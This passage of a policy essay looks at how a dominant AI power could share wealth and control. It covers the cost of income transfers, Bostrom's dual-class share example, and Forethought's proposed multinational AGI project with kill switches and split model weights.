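In Davidson's 99% scenario, the leader would have $99 of every $100 the world produced, and everyone else would share $1. If the leader gave away 1% of its output, or 99 cents, it would roughly double everyone else's income. The Marshall Plan cost Americans a little over 1% of their output and raised the recipients' incomes by 2 to 2.5%, so the same share of output would produce a percentage gain about forty times as large. Even at the 2025 rate of American aid, 0.09% of national income, the leader would raise everyone else's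 income by about 9%.

The cost falls steeply as the lead grows. The table compares it with what the leader would lose by ending all trade, using the same trade formula, a θ of 5 and no trade barriers:

| Leader's share of world output | Leader's loss of income if trade ended | Share of leader's output needed to double everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.9% | 100% |
| 70% | 6.9% | 43% |
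| 90% | 2.1% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

Sharing could thus become cheap as the strategic reasons for it fade. With 70% of world output, the leader would still gain a good deal from prosperous trading partners but could not come close to doubling their incomes without hardship. With 99%, it could double them easily but would have almost no commercial reason to. The low cost would make sharing easier to approve, but on this argument the motive would have to come mainly from moral belief, fear of epidemics and similar dangers, or earlier promises.

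Sharing AI itself would be most expensive while the leader was still approaching a decisive lead, when it still had strategic reasons to share. Leicht explains in *Cut Off* that an AI company cannot serve another customer almost for free, as a seller of ordinary software can, because every use takes up scarce chips. Any given level of ability gets cheaper over time, but each year's newest model tends to cost more than the previous year's. Foreign governments and firms that need the best system would have to compete with Americans for the same chips.

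### Sharing wealth and sharing control

Doubling other countries' incomes would barely change the leader's position. Suppose the leader is the United States, with 4.2% of the world's people and 99% of its output. The average American would be more than 2,000 times as rich as the average foreigner before the transfer and about 1,100 times as rich afterwards. Half of the foreigners' income would come from Washington, which could stop paying. GovAI warns that countries could come to rely on shared benefits and then have to accept the leader's demands to keep them.

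Ownership is harder to take away than an annual payment, but it need not bring control either. Bostrom describes an AI company with several classes of shares, all earning a part of the profits. In his example, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class C shares carry 1,000. If 99% of the shares were Class A and 1% were Class C, the Class C holders would have about 91% of the votes. Foreigners holding the Class A shares could then receive nearly all the profits and still be outvoted every time. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely distributed.

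Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, build advanced AI in a single project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes. Another 10% of the shares would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half divided equally among them and half by population. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty.

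Control would be shared much more narrowly. The United States could settle most questions alone, because these would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founding members, so Washington would need at least five of its partners to agree. This would give the allies more influence over AI than NATO gave them over American nuclear weapons, and Washington might accept it to secure their chips, money and scientists.

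A majority shareholder with a decisive lead could ignore the voting rules and take over the data centres. Forethought's proposal would therefore keep half of the data centres outside the United States, give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and split the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that using the weights would require consent from two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards are the clearest example of power-sharing in any of the plans. The United States would have to accept them while it still needed its partners.
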